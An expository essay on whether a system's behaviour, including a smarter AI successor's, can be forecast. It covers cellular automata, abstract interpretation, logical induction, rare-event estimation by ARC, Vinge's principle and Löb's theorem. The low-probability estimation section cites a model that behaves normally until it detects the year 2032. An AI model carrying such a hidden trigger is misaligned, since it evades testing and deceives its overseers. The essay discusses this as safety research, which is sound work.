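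*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the air molecules in a room move chaotically, yet the ideal gas law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature in a simple equation. It concludes that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". This is too optimistic, because the gas law can't predict where any molecule will be, and that question remains whichever variables are chosen. A coarse-grained forecast helps a designer only if the summary it relies on, such as an agent's goal, includes what the designer needs to know.

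### Reusing repeated work

A forecaster can sometimes get the exact result while skipping most of the steps, if the target repeats the same work many times. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program that finds the fortieth number by calling itself to find the two before it, and does the same for each of those, makes over 200 million calls, nearly all of which repeat earlier ones. A program that stores each number once it has found it needs only 38 additions.

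In 1984, Bill Gosper published a method, now known as *Hashlife*, that applies this idea to cellular automata. He designed it for grids such as the Game of Life, but it is easier to follow on a single row:

1. Four adjacent cells determine the middle two cells one step later. The program stores this result for each four-cell pattern it meets.
2. Eight adjacent cells determine the middle four cells two steps later. To find them, the program looks up three overlapping four-cell patterns for the first step and two more for the second.
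3. Each further doubling works the same way. A stretch twice as long gives a result twice as far ahead, and takes five look-ups of the shorter length.

After twenty doublings, Hashlife can use a stretch of about four million cells to compute the state of the middle two million 1,048,576 steps later. Direct simulation would take about three trillion updates. If the pattern repeats so much that only 100 different stretches occur at each length, Hashlife needs about 10,000 look-ups (20 × 100 × 5).

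Hashlife gives an exact result, but it skips most of the intermediate rows and needs memory for every distinct stretch of cells. If nothing repeats, it is slower than direct simulation, because each doubling of a stretch's length multiplies the number of look-ups by five and the number of direct updates by only four. Long stretches seldom repeat in random-looking regions such as the middle of the Rule 30 pattern, so Hashlife doesn't provide the missing shortcut.

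Short stretches of cells must repeat in any pattern, because there are so few possible ones. A simulation can exploit this by combining a rule with itself, the technique named in the title of *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (2024). After ten steps, a cell's colour depends on 21 cells of the starting row, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million, can move the whole row ten steps at once. This works for Rule 30 too, and replaces every ten updates with one look-up. But each extra step makes the table four times larger, so for a run of *n* steps, a table of manageable size speeds up the run only by a factor that grows like log *n*. Each look-up also reads 21 cells instead of three, much as in the linear speedup theorem.

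### Checking every run at once

Programmers often want to know whether any input can make a program do something wrong, such as divide by zero. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, checks for such errors by running the program on descriptions of values instead of the actual values.

Suppose a program starts with *x* = 1 and runs a loop a billion times. Each time, it reads one bit of input, adds 2 to *x* if the bit is 0, and multiplies *x* by 3 if it is 1. It then divides 100 by *x* − 10. We can tell whether it will ever divide by zero by tracking only whether *x* is odd or even. *x* starts odd, and adding 2 to an odd number or multiplying it by 3 gives another odd number. So *x* is still odd after one pass, and the same reasoning applies to every later pass, which means *x* can never be 10.

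Two small checks replace a billion passes and cover every possible input, but they don't give the value of *x*. If the program divided by *x* − 11, the analysis would have to warn of a possible division by zero. That warning would be correct, since the inputs 1, 1, 0 take *x* from 1 to 3, 9 and then 11.

Other warnings are false alarms. Suppose *x* can be any whole number and the program divides by *x* + *x* − 7. The divisor is never zero, because *x* + *x* is always even and so cannot equal 7. But the analysis records only that each *x* may be odd or even, so it treats the sum as possibly odd and warns of a division by zero. A sound analysis of this kind never misses an error of the type it checks for, but it also rejects some safe programs.

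More detailed descriptions can make the analysis slow. If it describes a counter by its lowest and highest values, the description changes on every pass: 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, then 0 to 3. For a loop of a billion passes, the analysis would take as long as the program. When a limit keeps growing, the Cousots' solution, called *widening*, replaces it with "no limit". The description then stops changing after a few passes, though it may no longer show that the counter stays below a billion.

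The method works on large programs. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero.

### Problems with no fastest program

The sceptic compares the number of steps a forecast takes with the number needed to run the successor. The Fibonacci example shows that the number of steps a program needs can depend heavily on how someone wrote it. Some tasks have no best possible program, so we can't always compare the forecast with that instead, though it might seem fairer.

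Manuel Blum's *speedup theorem*, proved in 1967, shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable amount of speedup, such as from *T* steps to log₂ *T*, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program can be sped up by that much. If one program takes *T*(*n*) steps on input *n*, another takes at most log₂ *T*(*n*) on all but finitely many inputs. On those inputs, when the first program takes a trillion steps, the second takes at most about 40. The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

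The proof crosses programs off a numbered list by defining the problem so that its answer differs from each crossed-off program's output on some input. The construction of problems that are hard on nearly every input does the same, but with different time limits. Here, program number *i* gets *h*(*n* − *i*) steps on input *n*, where *h* grows extremely fast, so programs further down the list get far less time. If program *i* solves the problem, it is never crossed off, so it must take more than *h*(*n* − *i*) steps on all but finitely many inputs.

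Computing an answer requires knowing which programs have already been crossed off. Most of the work goes into simulating the programs at the top of the list, because they have the largest limits. Because each program is crossed off at most once, a faster solver can store what happens to the first *k* programs and simulate only the rest. For any program that solves the problem, a large enough *k* gives a solver that is faster by the chosen amount, and a larger *k* gives an even faster one.

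This isn't a practical way to forecast, because the stored facts include which of the first *k* programs will never be crossed off, and no general procedure can determine that. Blum later showed that, for large enough speedups, no procedure can always turn a program into its faster counterpart. Zwirn excludes such problems by assuming that every function he considers has a best program, up to a constant factor. He reports the widespread belief that no natural problem behaves like Blum's.

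Even if that belief is correct, a designer can't assume that a successor's program is the fastest one for its task. The successor's running time is an upper limit on the computation needed to find its output. Showing that a forecaster can't be much faster would require a lower bound that covers every other method. Nobody has proved such a bound for Rule 30, even though its rule fits in one sentence.

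## Can a forecaster give good odds on a computation it cannot finish?

A forecaster with no shortcut and too few steps to run its target can still state a probability. In the first section, a forecaster gave a probability of about one half that the last number on a list was odd, without doing any squarings. But the rule and the starting number already determine whether that number is odd, so it isn't obvious what "one half" means.

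*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how a coin landed has to look at it, but someone who doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even can find out by calculation alone. The paper calls the second kind *logical* uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

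### Odds on a pseudorandom bit

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long string of bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses without knowing the seed. Blum Blum Shub, a design from the 1980s, repeatedly squares a number modulo *N*, as in Rivest's puzzle, and outputs the last binary digit of each result. Suppose a forecaster knows the seed and *N* but not the secret primes, and has time for only a million squarings. No known method would let it predict the trillionth bit better than by guessing, so it should give each value a probability of 50 per cent.

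This forecast makes sense as one of many. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. On a long list of such bits, a forecaster that always gives a 50 per cent chance of a 1 scores 0.25 every time. One that always gives 90 per cent scores 0.01 on the ones and 0.81 on the zeros. About half the bits are ones, so it averages about 0.41, which is worse. Running the generator would give a perfect score of 0, but the forecaster can't finish that computation.

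Kosoy (2016) formally defines this idea in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. For a given distribution of questions, an estimator is *optimal* if no other polynomial-time program has an average squared error lower by more than a negligible amount. Kosoy proves that if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then for some yes-or-no questions the optimal estimator always gives a probability of one half.

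On other questions, a little work improves a forecaster's estimate. In Kosoy's example, a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers ten to one that the number isn't prime. About 6 per cent of numbers of that size are prime. This number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24 per cent (Kosoy, who rounds earlier, gets 22), so the bet is worth taking. This bet loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but someone who accepted many such bets would come out well ahead.

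### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a program will output. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a stock market:

1. Each day, a slow deductive process proves a few more theorems.
2. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
3. The forecaster sets a price for each share. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent.
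4. Traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader can be any strategy that a polynomial-time program can compute.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Nobody knows what a statement's share is worth until the deductive process settles the statement, so the definition covers every combination of true and false that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. A trader beats the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount in any of these combinations while its possible gains have no limit.

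To show that a computable forecaster can meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues first show that for any single trader, there are always prices at which it cannot gain by buying or selling. They then combine all the traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader cannot gain by trading.

Several theorems follow from the criterion. Suppose a program outputs an even number on every input, and the proof for input *n* takes 2^*n* days to appear. If on day *n* the price of "the output on input *n* is even" kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and buy again, gaining at least 10 cents each time. The criterion rules out such unlimited gains, so the price on day *n* must approach $1, long before the proof arrives. The trader needs only an efficient way to write the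 statements down, and doesn't have to know why they are true.

A second theorem covers statements with no pattern that an efficient program can use. If the late digits of π have no such pattern, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and pay out $1 on only one in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents per share.

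### Odds on a target that defies its forecast

The contrary program *D* from the hierarchy proofs defeats any forecaster that must answer yes or no. Suppose a new version of *D* looks up the forecaster's price for "*D* will output yes today" and outputs yes only if the price is below 50 cents.

If the price stayed at 40 cents, *D* would output yes every day, and a trader who bought shares would gain 60 cents on each. If it stayed at 60 cents, *D* would output no, and a trader who sold shares would gain 60 cents on each. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, by the theorem on self-referential statements. If *D* used 80 cents as its threshold, the price would approach 80 cents.

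The theorem requires the amount each trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price, so a trader can't switch suddenly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. One that could would gain about 50 cents a share every day, because *D* outputs yes at 49.99 cents and no at 50.01. *D* itself can switch suddenly. The forecaster has therefore found odds that no permitted trader can exploit, but it hasn't worked out what *D* will do. For a designer, a forecast of 50 per cent is about as useful as "I don't know". The advantage over the yes-or-no forecaster is that *D* no longer forces it into an error, and its prices for all other statements still meet the criterion.

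### What logical induction costs

The theorems describe only what happens in the limit. The market would still meet the criterion if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can't make unlimited profits in a finite number of days. The theorems therefore give no guarantee to a designer who has to decide about one successor this week.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that it uses its resources inefficiently. It also can't prioritize particular statements, so a designer couldn't focus it on the one that matters, such as whether the successor will ever delete a file outside its own folder.

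### No forecaster is best at everything

If suitably hard pseudorandom bits exist, no forecaster can nearly match every other forecaster with the same time bound. The argument uses a target that outputs an endless string of such bits. Computing the *n*th bit takes 2^*n* steps if *n* is odd, 2 × 2^*n* if *n* is divisible by 2 but not by 4, 3 × 2^*n* if *n* is divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on. No forecaster with fewer steps can do better than guess.

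A forecaster with 4 × 2^*n* steps for the *n*th bit can compute every bit except each sixteenth one, which it has to guess. A rival with 5 × 2^*n* steps, a time bound of the same order, can also compute half of the bits that the first forecaster guesses. That is 100 of the first 3,200 bits, so the rival gives the true string 2¹⁰⁰ times as much probability. This ratio grows without limit as the string gets longer, and every forecaster with a time bound of this order has such a rival.

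The rival takes only a quarter more steps, so the result is less damaging than the ratio suggests. It also leaves open whether a forecaster with a much larger time bound could nearly match every forecaster with a smaller one.

The hierarchy theorems show that machines can solve more problems exactly when given more time. *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems*, an online post, suggests that more time probably also allows better estimates, as measured by Kosoy's squared error. Its natural candidate for a hard problem is estimating the average output of a randomly chosen program with a given time limit. But the usual proof technique works whatever oracle the machines can consult, and the post describes an oracle that gives random answers and lets fast estimators do as well as slow ones. The technique therefore can't prove that more time allows better estimates.

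The discussion below the post sketches another proof, using the known hierarchy for coin-tossing machines that receive one bit of advice. The hierarchy supplies a problem that such a machine can solve but no faster one can. The machine has one average output when its advice bit is set to 0 and another when it is set to 1. If fast estimators existed for both, a fast machine could use its own advice bit to pick the right estimator and solve the problem, a contradiction. At least one of the two averages must therefore be hard to estimate quickly. The argument avoids the difficulty with "clear answers" because every coin-tossing program has an average output. However, it is only a sketch, and it doesn't cover the case where an efficient program must be able to generate the questions.

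A forecaster might instead try to imitate a random target by producing outputs with the same frequencies. Watson (2013), in *Time hierarchies for sampling distributions*, also proves that for some targets, any program with sufficiently less time than the target does hardly better at this than picking outputs uniformly at random.

Even the best estimator for one family of questions can be hard to obtain. Kosoy proves that, under a suitable definition of "negligible", every problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator may receive a short piece of advice. The advice is the text of the best short program for those questions, and the theorem doesn't count the work of finding it. Without advice, an optimal estimator may not exist. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a summary from the institute where Kosoy did this work, explains that several estimators can each be better on different questions, with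 no way to improve on all of them at once.

Kosoy also describes a case where a program can find a good estimator on its own. If it can generate sample questions with roughly correct answers, it can test every short program on them and keep the one with the lowest squared error.

### Strong predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers predictors that have unlimited time but are given only the part so far of a sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

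For any predictor *p*, a program can run *p* and always output the opposite of its next prediction. *p* is wrong about every symbol of this sequence, and the program that produces it is only slightly longer than *p*. If *p* learns every sequence that programs of up to *n* bits can produce, the program that contradicts *p* must be longer than *n* bits, so *p* must be at least about *n* bits long. Legg also constructs a predictor of roughly *n* + 2·log₂ *n* bits that learns all these sequences. The shortest predictor that learns every sequence produced by programs of up to a million bits is therefore about a million bits long.

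Tossing coins doesn't help the predictor, because the program can output whichever symbol *p* gives a lower probability. The theorem also holds if the measure of complexity includes running time.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. Legg's theorem also applies only to forecasts made from past behaviour, so it doesn't limit a designer that can run its successor's code on a universal machine.

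Predicting a program from its past behaviour may be impossible in general when time is limited. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) gives a method that learns to predict the output of any efficient randomized program, provided one can efficiently approximate the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given text. For a program 1,000 bits long, the method needs about a million observations, ignoring constants, to predict to within 10 percentage points in nine rounds out of ten.

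Their time bound is a power of the target's running time, so the method isn't guaranteed to be faster than running the target. The assumption behind the method is also probably false. Hirahara and Nanashima note that efficient prediction of this kind is possible only if one-way functions don't exist, even when the prediction only has to work on average. Most modern cryptography relies on one-way functions existing.

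### Why sampling misses rare events

A designer may care more about how often something happens over many inputs than about a single run. The usual way to estimate this is to run the successor on random inputs and count. Suppose the successor wrongly deletes a file with probability 10⁻⁹ per task, which would mean about a thousand deletions in a trillion tasks. In a million test runs, there is a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing none. If one occurs, the estimate is one in a million, a thousand times too high. Even with a billion runs, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. To bring the typical error down to 10 per cent, the designer needs to see about 100 deletions, which takes about 100 billion runs.

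In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2025) points out that rare failures can become common when conditions change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests on today's inputs would reveal this.

*Importance sampling* can help if the designer knows which inputs might cause the deletion. Suppose it happens only when the input contains a particular phrase, which appears in one input in a million, and that one in a thousand of those inputs causes a deletion. The designer can run 100,000 inputs that all contain the phrase, see about 100 deletions, and multiply the observed rate by one in a million. But the estimate will be too low if other phrases also cause deletions.

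ARC's work from 2024 compared such methods on language models with one to four layers. One alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. It did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. (Extrapolating rare behaviour from test samples comes up again with forecasts of larger models.)

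### Presuming independence

A forecaster could also work out a probability from the target's internal structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked in 2022 whether there is a general method for doing this, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They started from the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

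For example, suppose a circuit has three random input bits and outputs 1 if "the first and second are both 1" and "the second and third are both 1". Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 a sixteenth of the time. But both conditions use the second bit, and accounting for this gives the correct answer of an eighth.

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* shows how much computation this approach could save. If a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. A designer would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe, but only about three million to estimate the conditions separately. The saving depends entirely on independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times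 higher than the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's post also proposes a *matching sampling principle*. Suppose a designer would need 10,000 runs to estimate a network's average output to a certain accuracy. Under the principle, there is an explanation of the network, at most a constant factor longer than the network itself, that lets a *mechanistic* method reach the same accuracy with about as much computation as those runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the method deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples. If such a method checked 100 inputs and the network output 1 each time, it would count only those 100 outputs as known, without assuming that the rest were similar.

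An explanation could satisfy ARC's first version of the principle just by stating the answer. To prevent this, the revised version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC conjectures that a program could find this explanation by building it alongside the network during training, with about as much computation as the training itself.

The principle guarantees only that a method can match sampling, so it wouldn't by itself reduce the compute that forecasts need. ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The principle also covers ordinary programs, such as all those limited to a million steps. Even for these programs, it concerns averages over many inputs, so it wouldn't let a forecaster predict a single run of *D*.

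By the time of the post, ARC had matched sampling on some problems with random ingredients, such as finding how likely a random direction is to be within 90 degrees of every direction on a random list.

### Structural estimates against sampling

Wu and colleagues tested a mechanistic method on *multilayer perceptrons*, simple neural networks, with random weights. They used it to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed function to each sum. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0.

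For a single ReLU whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 draws. A whole network has no such simple formula, so Wu and colleagues summarize the distribution of values at each layer with *cumulants*, which they carry forward from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

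The method can calculate exactly how multiplying by weights changes the cumulants, and it approximates the ReLUs with polynomials. It also drops all cumulants above a chosen order, which amounts to assuming that the neurons have no further statistical relationships. Keeping more orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version needs fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor equal to the layer width. The proof applies when the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough, and it covers networks that use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

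They also compared the two methods on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, giving both the same number of arithmetic operations. To estimate the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the new method had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error. With four, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, the new method did worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

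For rare events, they changed the last step of four-layer networks to output 1 if a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The method used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples. Its error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about two in a million, which a sample of that size would almost always miss. It did better than every other method they tried for probabilities down to about one in 50 million, which is still some 20 times the probability of the 10⁻⁹ deletion.

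Counting operations also makes the method look faster than it is, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time in the current software. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this. And the method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which a designer may not have for the requests users will send.

The method's biggest limitation is that it has good guarantees only for random networks, while a successor would be a trained one. As a test, Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights were no longer random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. Wu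 and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

They also conjecture that, given a record of how a network was trained, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. If they are right, such a method could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play any games.

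## Must a designer foresee what a smarter successor will do?

The sceptic's argument assumes that a system can't improve itself safely unless it forecasts what its successor will do. Vinge's principle casts doubt on this assumption. It holds that a designer must approve a smarter agent's design without knowing the agent's exact future actions. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about a smarter-than-human mind. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

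### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

The usual example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in a wiki to which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily, points out that anyone who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by playing it. The programmers couldn't play that well, so to build Deep Blue they had to give up always predicting its exact moves unaided.

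Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching through possible continuations and picking the move that led to the positions it scored highest. According to LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, its programmers could conclude from this method that it would try to win and would be good at it, without working through any particular game.

Many of a stronger player's individual moves are still predictable. A beginner can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a piece. But someone who predicts 38 of a grandmaster's 40 moves may still lose by playing the moves they predict, if the other two decide the game. The principle fails in very simple games. In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows how to force a draw can do so even against a smarter opponent.

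A reader commenting under the Arbital entry objects that a person could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computation on paper. This is true, but the person would be running the program step by step, and very slowly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who examined one position a second without a break would need more than 1,100 years to find that one move. The commenter concludes that Vinge's principle holds only under time constraints. That seems right, and it means that the principle sets no minimum number of steps for a forecast. A designer with a much faster computer could know Deep Blue's move before Deep Blue played it.

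### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess players have ratings, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises it to about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player should therefore score about 99 points in 100 games. This forecast takes one subtraction and a short formula, with no search through chess positions.

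The ratings had to come from earlier games, but the same ratings can be used for many forecasts. Two thousand players can form about two million pairs, and their 2,000 ratings are enough to make a forecast for every pair. A new successor has no rating yet, so its designer has to let it play some games or estimate its strength from earlier models.

A forecast of a chess game's result doesn't follow from forecasts of the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, a weaker player gives a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The weaker player's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, even though the player expects different results against them.

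Suppose on every turn the weaker player gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that are in fact blunders. RandomBlue blunders on one turn in twenty, so it has an 87 per cent chance of blundering at least once over 40 moves. Deep Blue hardly ever blunders, because the 5 per cent reflects the weaker player's inability to tell which moves are bad. An unexpected move is good news for the opponent if RandomBlue made it, but bad news if Deep Blue did, because Deep Blue rated it above all the moves the opponent thought better.

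### What such a forecast needs

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there, but he doesn't need to know where the drive starts.

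Yudkowsky's forecast covers only the end of the drive, whereas in coarse-graining the summary follows its own rule at every step. This kind of forecast can also work for a system that isn't intelligent. One commenter points out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes the room's temperature predictable even if nobody can predict when the heating will come on. The thermostat responds to any departure from 20°C, so different weather leads to different actions but much the same temperature.

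A forecast of this kind needs a known goal, evidence that the target is competent enough to reach it, and a limited set of possible results. In chess, the goal is to win, ratings measure competence, and a game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss.

The goal is the hardest of these to establish for a trained system. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes or to like red, in which case it might paint the ground red if it gets some paint. Its behaviour in the maze fits both goals. They accept that knowing a hard-wired goal would solve the prediction problem, but call such goals a "technological fantasy" for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

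Evidence of competence may also stop applying when the task changes. An 800-point rating lead in ordinary chess doesn't give the odds for a game where the stronger player starts without a queen. And if two players are equally strong, the rating formula gives 0.5 however well anyone understands their goals.

Chess has a limited set of results because the game takes place on a board. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An agent with internet access has far more ways to reach its goal. Even a correct forecast that it will succeed may leave out what matters most to the designer. A coding successor can delete a file outside its folder while completing its task, just as the friend can reach the airport by driving dangerously.

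### Trusting actions the designer can't name

A designer can sometimes establish a fact about every action its successor might take without listing any of them. Suppose a successor estimates the chance of success for each of a million plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The designer examines only one of these plans and finds that it has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the successor's estimates are correct, the plan it chooses has at least a 90 per cent chance, whichever plan it is.

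The conclusion depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the successor mistakenly gives one bad plan in a thousand an estimate of 99 per cent, the list contains about a thousand such plans, and the successor will rank any of them above the designer's plan. A larger search makes such a mistake more likely to decide the outcome.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to formalize this kind of trust by studying agents that act on formal proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't capture abstract reasoning about a smarter successor. The researchers didn't expect real systems to rely entirely on proofs, but considered them the best formal model available.

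In the simplest version, the successor takes an action only after proving that it is safe. The designer would like to reason as follows:

1. For every action the successor takes, there is a proof that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

If the successor uses the same proof system as the designer, the designer can't establish the second line. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system that can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" can already prove *P*. If *P* is "1 = 2", a system that could prove this conditional could also prove that 1 = 2. So no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

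If the designer knew which action the successor would take and had the proof, it could check that proof directly. But *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems, notes that this requires the designer to predict the specific action, which Vinge's principle rules out. The designer could instead choose a successor with a weaker proof system, one that its own system can prove reliable. That successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so the proof systems would get weaker with each generation.

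Löb's theorem also causes problems outside formal proof. Many models in game theory and computer science rely on standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential statements, and proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

Some ways around the theorem lead to a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the *procrastination paradox* in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will ensure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. *Vingean Reflection* reports that one proposed solution, Marcello's Waterfall, fails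 in this way, and that two others, parametric polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, don't. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the results so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any outcome above a fixed threshold.

More recent work replaces proof with probability, because Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They first prove that an agent has this trust if it chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous computation. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent does no real reasoning about its later versions.

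Their main theorem covers an agent that works out each choice separately. The agent knows that its later versions will pick whichever action has the highest expected value, but not which action that will be. Under several assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this assumption comes close to violating Vinge's principle. They call their results "mathematical sketches" and hope to base a more realistic version on logical induction. Because the theorem uses the agent's own beliefs, an agent with false beliefs could trust a successor that it ought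 to change.

### Checking is not forecasting

A designer may be able to check a result that it couldn't have computed. Finding the factors of 7,614,829 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 271 and 28,099 takes one multiplication.

The saving can be much larger. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers by the school method takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer without repeating the work. His method picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and compares the result with the claimed answer times the same column. Each random column exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Checking with twenty columns takes about six billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the original work, and misses a wrong answer at most about once in a million times.

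Even the long chain of squarings in a time-lock puzzle has a quick check. The cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak described one in 2018, for suitably chosen *N*:

1. The solver claims that *t* squarings modulo *N* turn *x* into *y*, and also sends *m*, the number halfway along the chain.
2. The checker now has two claims to test, that *t*/2 squarings turn *x* into *m* and that *t*/2 squarings turn *m* into *y*.
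3. The checker picks a random number *r* and combines them into one claim, that *t*/2 squarings turn *x*^*r* · *m* into *m*^*r* · *y*.
4. They repeat this until only one squaring is left, which the checker does itself.

If the original claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false, and almost every choice of *r* makes the combined claim false. Checking a chain of 80 trillion squarings takes only about 47 rounds and tens of thousands of multiplications in total. But a solver without the secret primes can't send *y* until it has done all 80 trillion squarings, so the checker doesn't learn the answer any earlier.

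This is an *interactive proof*, in which a checker with little computing power questions a solver with much more. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed one for *delegated computation*, where someone gives a job to a more powerful machine and wants to be sure of the answer. For any job that many processors working together could finish quickly, their checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

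A designer could require a successor to attach such a certificate to each result, and reject any result that fails the check. This gives some protection without a forecast, but only against the errors that the certificate covers. For example, a certificate that the successor followed its program correctly when it output "delete this file" doesn't show that anyone wanted the file deleted.

A proof about the successor's code can cover runs that haven't happened yet. If somebody supplies a proof that the code never writes outside its own folder, the designer can check it to forecast that behavior. Checking may take very few steps, but someone must first find the proof, which can take far more work.

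### Do intelligence and unpredictability rise together?

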